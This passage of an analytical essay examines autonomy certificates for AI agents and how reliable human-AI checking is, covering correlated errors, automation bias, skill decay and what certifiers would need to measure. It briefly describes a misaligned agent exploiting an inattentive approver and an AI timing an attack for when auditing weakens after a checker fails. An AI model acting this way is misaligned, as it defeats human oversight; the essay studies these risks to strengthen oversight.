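| L3 | consultant | the agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but not take over |
| L4 | approver | the agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
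| L5 | observer | the user can read the records and switch the agent off, but has no other control |

An autonomy certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a specified model, instructions, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit the agent to an independent body with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

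The idea helps avoid the error of leaving people out of tests, which can affect the autonomy thresholds described earlier. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that needs approval to do so. A test without people would make the L4 agent look safer, but the two agents carry similar risks if a user can give that approval with one click.

Feng and colleagues suggest assigning levels through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If not, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. Its level depends on the least user involvement it needs to reach that rate.

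This procedure measures how much help the agent needs, not how much control it leaves to the user. Suppose an agent completes 70 per cent of tasks alone, 85 per cent with approvals and 92 per cent with advice. It is an L5 agent if the required rate is 60 per cent, L4 if the rate is 80 per cent and L3 if it is 90 per cent, although its behaviour has not changed. The procedure also has no obvious level for an agent that often fails but never asks for help, which may be the most dangerous kind. A certifying body should instead test the controls themselves, for example by checking whether the agent always stops before a consequential action and whether it obeys a refusal.

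Certificates could also help agents from different companies work together. An agent could read another's certificate before giving it a task, and developers could avoid unsuitable combinations. For example, a system of only L1 agents would do nothing, because each would be waiting for instructions, while a system of only L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit it.

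Feng and colleagues count an AI agent as a "user" if it makes the request, so an L4 certificate does not mean that a person approves anything. Suppose a company's purchasing agent holds an L4 certificate and asks for approval before each payment. Its user is a planning agent at L5, which approves every request automatically. Both certificates are correct, yet the company makes payments that no person has approved. A certificate for use between agents would need to specify which approvals must come from a person and forbid agents from delegating those approvals to other agents.

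The hardest case for the proposal is a change of user. Suppose a certifying body tests an L4 agent with an attentive approver. Over 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, the approver stops 18 and lets two through. A company then deploys the same agent with an employee who has other work to do and stops only two of the 20 harmful requests. Eighteen harmful actions now go ahead, nine times as many as in the test.

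The certificate would remain valid. The agent is still at L4 because it has the same model and tools, works in the same software, and still asks for approval every time. Yet if the company had used the certificate as evidence of safety, it would have repeated Boeing's mistake of testing with someone who was ready for the problem and relying on someone who was not. Feng and colleagues list careless approval as an open question for L4 agents, and raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with its user's, could exploit an inattentive user to get risky actions approved.

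A certificate could deal with this by including conditions on the user, much as Regulation No. 157 makes automated driving depend on an available driver. It might require a minimum time for each approval and limit the number of requests per hour. The company could also insert harmless test requests that the user ought to reject. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto the X-ray screens that security staff watch. If the company inserted ten test requests and required the user to reject at least seven, the attentive approver, who catches 90 per cent, would pass about 99 times in 100. The distracted one, who catches 10 per cent, would almost never pass.

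Someone who failed could get more time, fewer requests or a colleague's help. Until then, the agent would have to lose permission to take consequential actions, because moving it down to L3 or L2 instead would only give the same inattentive person more to do.

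## Reliability when human and machine share the same errors

A person who catches most planted errors may still miss the same real ones as the AI. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives an optimistic estimate of how much the two catch between them. The creators of a laboratory safety test had judged current AI models unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70 per cent accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that even a mediocre AI can make a laboratory safer as a second check on a person. If a researcher finds 80 per cent of hazards and an AI finds 70 per cent, Radpour calculates that the two together miss only 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3).

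The general point is sound, because an AI that fails a test on its own may still be a useful second check. But the figure of 6 per cent assumes that the errors are independent, so the AI finds 70 per cent of the hazards the person missed, the same share as for any other hazards. It also assumes that the person accepts every correct finding from the AI and keeps all of their own. Radpour warns about complacency and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but the calculation allows for neither.

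### Missing the same hazards

The solo scores alone allow any joint miss rate from 0 to 20 per cent. If the AI finds everything the person misses, the rate is 0. If the AI misses all of those hazards and others besides, the rate is 20 per cent, and the AI adds nothing. The formula is

P(both miss) = h × a + φ × √[h(1 − h) × a(1 − a)],

where h and a are the human's and the AI's miss rates and φ is the correlation between their misses. Independence means that φ is 0. Errors are correlated when φ is above 0, so that the two miss the same cases more often than independence would predict. With φ at 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.183, or about 13 per cent. The AI still finds 70 per cent of all hazards, but only a third of those the person misses.

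Even so, the AI can help a lot when the person is performing badly. Radpour's table includes a tired researcher on a night shift who finds only half of the hazards. If the researcher's and the AI's errors were independent, together they would miss 15 per cent. A correlation of 0.4 between their errors raises this to 24 per cent, still less than half of what the researcher would miss alone.

Errors can be correlated even if the person and the AI never see each other's work, because some hazards are hard for both. Suppose half of the hazards are easy and half are hard. The person misses 5 per cent of the easy ones and 35 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI misses 10 and 50 per cent. Their averages are still 20 and 30 per cent. If their errors are independent within each group, both miss 0.5 per cent of the easy hazards and 17.5 per cent of the hard ones. That is 9 per cent of all hazards,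 compared with 6 per cent if their errors were independent overall.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) traces this argument to Eckhardt and Lee, who studied programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification. Knight and Leveson then tested 27 such programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Campagner and colleagues list independence, given the true answer, among the standard assumptions of research on human-AI decisions, and describe it as an idealised setting in which neither member has seen the other's output. Keeping the members apart is necessary for independence but not sufficient, since the programs shared failures even though separate teams wrote them.

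Reliability engineers call the general problem common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components at once. As *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) explains, such failures defeat redundancy, and using different kinds of component reduces them but never removes them completely. A simple model of two identical components assumes that a fraction β of each one's failures also disables the other. If each fails with probability q, both fail with probability

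βq + [(1 − β)q]².

In a nuclear example from *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), β is 0.045 for a group of hardware components and 0.429 for a group of software components. If each component fails once in 1,000 demands, two independent components would both fail once in a million. The formula gives 46 times in a million for the hardware and 429 for the software. The correlation formula fits people and AI systems better because they are not identical components, but multiplying their failure rates also understates how often both fail when they share the same errors.

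A correlation of 0.4 between human and machine errors is realistic for at least some safety work. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including tasks such as spotting deception by an AI and unsafe plans by AI agents. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet model. Both were wrong on 22 per cent of questions, but only 13 per cent would be expected if their errors were independent.

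On held-out questions, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model, and 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. On these tasks, a group of people was therefore a better second check on an AI than another AI of similar accuracy. The correlations may be somewhat too high, because the researchers accepted datasets in which up to 10 per cent of the reference answers could be wrong. When a reference answer is wrong, a person and an AI who both give the true answer are counted as making the same error. The researchers also chose tasks on which models often fail, so the figures may not apply to other tasks.

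### When the person follows the AI

The second assumption fails if people reject some of the AI's correct findings or give up some of their own. With a correlation of 0.4 between their misses, the person and the AI miss the same 13.3 of every 100 hazards, the person alone misses another 6.7, and the AI alone misses another 16.7. This table shows how many hazards the team misses, depending on how the person treats these findings.

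| What the person does | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if φ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all the AI's correct findings and keeps all their own | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| Rejects one in five of the AI's findings that they had missed | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| Also gives up one in five of the hazards that only they would have found | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| Also gives up two in five instead of one in five | 18.4 | 21.3 |

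The last two rows add automation bias, in which the AI's list omits a hazard and the person drops that hazard or never looks for it. In the last row, where errors are correlated, the team misses more than the 20 hazards the person would have missed alone.

Accepting everything the AI reports would avoid the first kind of loss, but it would also mean accepting its false alarms. Radpour regards a false alarm as mere "operational friction" compared with a missed hazard. But someone who has learned that two warnings in three are false will probably start to ignore some of the real ones.

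Shi and colleagues' data suggest that people give up correct judgements. When people were shown three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons and in random order, their overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. When Gemini divided the question into parts and suggested answers to most of them, overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

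Calculated from these figures, the correlation between human and AI errors rose from 0.39 to 0.62 with the first method and from 0.41 to 0.68 with the second. People with AI help therefore shared the AI's errors about as much as another AI would. Xu and colleagues similarly found that, on the questions where their model was least confident, people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

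Of these tasks, judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe was the closest to finding hazards. People recognised 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans without help, and 81.2 and 84.9 per cent with the two kinds of help. They also judged safe plans more accurately with help, so they may have become more willing to call any plan safe rather than worse at distinguishing safe plans from unsafe ones. Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused these differences, because the study compared conditions without isolating the effect of the help.

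Shared errors can also make people too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models "correlation neglect", in which a person treats agreement with the AI as independent confirmation and so counts the same evidence twice. Suppose one machine in ten has a hazard and neither the person nor the AI ever raises a false alarm. If both report that a machine is safe, the chance that it has a hazard is 0.7 per cent if their errors are independent, but 1.5 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. In the second case, a person who assumes independence will underestimate the risk by about half.

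### The competence shadow

These problems also affect the people who write safety analyses. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) considers engineers who use an AI to list the ways a product could cause harm. The main example is a robot that looks after elderly people at home. An AI that has learned from general writing about robots might list mechanical failures and collisions but omit the ways someone with dementia might respond to a warning signal. Engineers who read such an incomplete list then overlook hazards they would have found without it, an effect Siddique calls the competence shadow.

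Siddique describes four mechanisms and assigns each a number for how much of the engineer's ability to find additional hazards remains.

| Mechanism | What happens | Ability remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | engineers look for the kinds of hazard the AI listed | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | they spend most of their time checking the list instead of looking for gaps | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | they doubt and drop hazards the AI did not mention | 0.7 |
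| Time compression | managers shorten the analysis because the AI was quick | 0.6 |

The model multiplies these numbers, which leaves the engineer with 10 per cent of their usual ability. An engineer who would normally find 85 per cent of hazards then finds only 8.6 per cent of those the AI missed. If the AI finds 65 per cent of all hazards, the engineer finds another 3 per cent (0.086 × 0.35), for a total of 68 per cent.

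The result depends on how the team arranges the work. Siddique compares four arrangements with a baseline of 85 per cent for a person working alone.

| Arrangement | How it works | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | the AI writes the analysis and people review it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | people and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | people do the analysis, and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
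| Human-initiated exploration | a person analyses first, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% |

Siddique calls the numbers behind these results illustrative and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The results, including the 68 per cent figure, are therefore calculated from assumed values rather than from data on real engineers.

### Checking the figures

Some of the results do not follow from the model either. The paper states that an AI must find at least 74 per cent of hazards for the serial arrangement to match the person alone. Its own formula for this threshold is

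q_AI ≥ q_h(1 − s) / (1 − s × q_h),

where q_AI and q_h are the shares of hazards the AI and the human find alone, and s is the share of the engineer's ability that remains. With q_h at 0.85 and s at 0.1008, the threshold is 0.836, or about 84 per cent. An AI that found 75 per cent would pass the published threshold, but the team would find only 77 per cent, eight points below the person alone.

The 88 per cent for independent analysis comes from three people and an AI, while the baseline is one person. With one person and the AI, the formula gives 84 per cent, slightly below the baseline. With three people and no AI, it gives 87.8 per cent, so nearly all the apparent gain comes from the additional people.

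Even the 84 per cent cannot be right. The model counts every hazard that either the person or the AI found, and the person alone finds 85 per cent, so the joint figure can't be lower than that. The error comes from the formula's term for blind spots, which raises the person's own miss rate above the assumed 15 per cent. The correlation formula given earlier avoids this problem. For one person and one AI with a correlation of 0.4, it gives a joint miss rate of 12 per cent, so together they find 88 per cent of the hazards. Siddique's figure may therefore be reasonable for one person, although the paper's formula does not produce it.

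Time pressure matters more. According to the paper, managers may also shorten the person's work in the human-first arrangement, but its 90 per cent figure leaves this out. Applying the same reduction as in the serial arrangement lowers the person's share from 85 to 51 per cent and the team's from 90 to 67, about the same as when the AI goes first. Having the person go first therefore helps only if managers give people enough time, and the paper wrongly attributes the differences in its table entirely to how people and AI work together.

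The assumed shadow may also be too strong. Under attention allocation, the most severe mechanism, an engineer with 30 per cent of the time is assumed to find 30 per cent as many hazards, but people probably find the most obvious ones first. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people helped by an AI kept 56 to 60 per cent of their unaided accuracy on the questions it got wrong. If engineers kept 56 per cent of their ability to find what the AI missed, the serial arrangement would find about 82 per cent of hazards, which is still below 85 but much closer to it than 68. The comparison is rough, because answering short questions differs from analysing a robot.

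The advice to let people form a view before they see the AI's still holds. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which over-reliance on AI fell when the design required people to do this.

### Losing the ability to check

A review process can also weaken over time if people rarely have to check anything without help. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) collects evidence of this from aviation and medicine. Airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. In a simulator test of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. The FAA encouraged more manual flying in 2013, but a government audit in 2016 found that the agency did not have a good way to determine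 how often pilots flew manually.

After several centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) during colonoscopy, doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4 per cent before. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the drop.

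Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of how an organisation might let such skills decline. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for, weighing the cost against the harm from uncaught errors. Human skill and an automated checker can both catch errors. When the checker is very good, additional human skill prevents few errors, so the organisation saves money by cutting practice. Its people are then less prepared when the checker stops working.

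The table shows the percentage of errors detected in a simulation with three checkers of different quality, after each had worked for a long time and then failed.

| Checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors overall, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weakest, because its checker usually works. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for the other. Average accuracy would therefore be a poor guide for a certifier who needs the people to cope when the checker fails.

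The recovery in the last column depends on the organisation noticing the failure and starting retraining at once, which nobody has a reason to do if the checker fails silently. The model also assumes that the human and the checker supply independent information, so the exact percentages would change if the two shared errors. Gan and Gan do not present these percentages as measured rates.

Retraining people after the checker fails doesn't protect decisions made before the training takes effect. Suppose people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and the training first helps in the fourth period after the failure. To stay at or above the required skill level until then, they must start with about 37 per cent more skill than they need (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37).

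The timing matters even more if an attacker can choose when to act. AI control aims to keep systems safe even if the AI is trying to cause harm. Some proposals for it use people to audit suspicious outputs and assume that an audit always exposes an attack. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5 per cent of errors just after a long-working checker fails. An AI that could wait for that moment would face much weaker auditing than average.

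Organisations can keep these skills by requiring practice. US nuclear regulators require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and all operators take an annual operating test. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check work with AI: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the number of errors people must detect, because hours of practice do not guarantee skill.

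### Qualifying the workflow

Safety standards already call for companies to qualify certain software tools by showing that they work correctly. Siddique argues that this is not enough for an AI that helps with safety analysis, and that certifiers should qualify the whole workflow. An incomplete list of hazards may lead reviewers to miss the hazards it omits, even if everything on it is true. Two finished analyses can also look identical even if engineers thought one through carefully and only edited the other.

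Under Siddique's proposal, an assessor would ask which arrangement the team used for each part of the analysis, whether the AI was good enough for that arrangement, and where each safety claim came from. The first and third questions would be useful now. A company could save a dated copy of the engineers' own analysis before they see the AI's, so that an assessor could see what changed. The question of whether the AI was good enough is not ready for use, because the published threshold is wrong and even the corrected one depends on assumed values.

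The name of an arrangement is also a poor guide to how well it works. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, showing people three possible answers improved their accuracy on questions about bias by more than 30 percentage points but reduced it on a set of factual questions by 26. A certifier would therefore need evidence for the particular task, and could not approve all independent analysis or reject all serial review.

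Qualifying the workflow also cannot replace evidence about the tool. An update could change which hazards the AI misses even if its overall accuracy and the workflow stay the same. If the AI now misses the hazards that people also miss, the joint miss rate rises. The certifier therefore needs to qualify a particular version of the AI in a particular workflow and require a new test when either changes.

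The certifier's own use of AI raises the same problem. Ghanem points out that standards for independent verification usually rely on organisational separation, such as a different team, management and budget. Two companies can meet these conditions and still license the same AI model. If a manufacturer used the model to write a hazard analysis and an assessor uses it to look for gaps, both may overlook the same hazard. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors are becoming more correlated as the models improve.

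Ghanem proposes measuring independence with the coincident-failure ratio, which compares how often errors get past both members of the team with how often they would if the two failed independently. If a reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors that other people planted but 30 per cent of those in the AI's own work, the ratio is 3, and assuming independence would understate the errors that get past both by a factor of three. A separate organisation using a different model should usually have a lower ratio, but this has to be tested.

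### Testing the assessor's understanding

A certifier might follow a good workflow and still approve an argument without understanding it. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) proposes that the assessment also cover what developers, assessors and decision-makers understand. AI can produce safety documents that read well and agree with one another even though nobody understands the assumptions behind them. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

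Bloomfield proposes two documents. An Understanding Basis would explain why the available understanding is enough for a particular decision and what could change that judgement. In a Personal Understanding Statement, each participant would set out what they understand about the system, the evidence and the remaining doubts. The process would include "designed friction", meaning pauses and questions that make it harder to accept an automated result without thinking.

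A Personal Understanding Statement would add another document to a process that already produces too many, and an AI could write a convincing one. Bloomfield's suggested tests are more promising. Reviewers could receive a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw, retell a formal argument as a coherent story, or defend their judgement after losing access to the AI. These tests are harder to fake than a statement, and they would show whether reviewers could find a problem that the AI had missed.

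Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary and reports no trial of either document. An assessor can understand an argument well and still miss a hazard, so evidence of understanding should supplement a test of hazard detection. The principle is still right for anyone who has to accept responsibility for a decision, because an assessor who can't explain why a system is safe without the AI's help can't independently check the AI's explanation.

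### What a certifier would have to measure

A certifier who wants to count a person and an AI as two safeguards needs evidence about how they fail together. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that AI developers often argue that a system is no worse than an existing human or automated process that nobody certified. Supporting that argument requires measuring the existing process under varied conditions, because a person who finds 80 per cent of hazards in a morning test may find far fewer at night.

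| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| The person's unaided miss rate | Plant known errors in ordinary work and test people without AI, at their normal speed and hours |
| Overlap | Check how many of the errors the person missed the AI also missed |
| Reliance | Record people's judgements before and after they see the AI's output |
| False alarms | Include cases without errors |
| Loss of skill | Repeat the unaided test after months of normal use |
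| Recovery | Time how long it takes to restore the AI, train people or bring in help |

Most of these measurements can come from the same set of cases. If people record a judgement before seeing the AI's output, testers can measure how much the errors overlap and see which correct findings people abandon after seeing it. Ghanem suggests comparing how often people overrule the AI with how often it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten and a reviewer has approved 500 cases without an objection, the reviewer is probably not checking them.

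Gan and Gan offer another test, based on a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). It is z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a distance on the normal curve. If the human and the AI supply independent information, and the person combines it well, then

d′(together)² = d′(human)² + d′(AI)².

Suppose a person and an AI each raise false alarms on 5 per cent of clean cases, and the person detects 50 per cent of errors while the AI detects 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, together they should detect 91 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. A lower result means that they share errors, the person defers to the AI or ignores it, or the AI's output is too coarse to use fully. Testers also need the individual judgements to tell these causes apart.

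The tests also have to be large enough. Suppose people and an AI look for 200 planted hazards and both miss the same 27, or 13.5 per cent. The true joint miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 19 per cent. Such a test is large enough to reject the 6 per cent expected under independence in the opening example, but too imprecise to show that a team meets a strict safety limit. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the joint miss rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 planted hazards with no joint misses.

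Planted errors also cover only the kinds of problem that someone thought to plant. The most worrying hazards may be those that the engineers did not think of and the AI's training data did not include, and no test of known errors can show how often both would miss them. For known hazards, a certifier with only the two solo miss rates should not multiply 20 per cent by 30 per cent to get a joint miss rate of 6 per cent, because the solo rates are equally consistent with a joint rate of 20 per cent. Even 20 per cent is too low if seeing the AI's list makes people overlook hazards they would have found alone.
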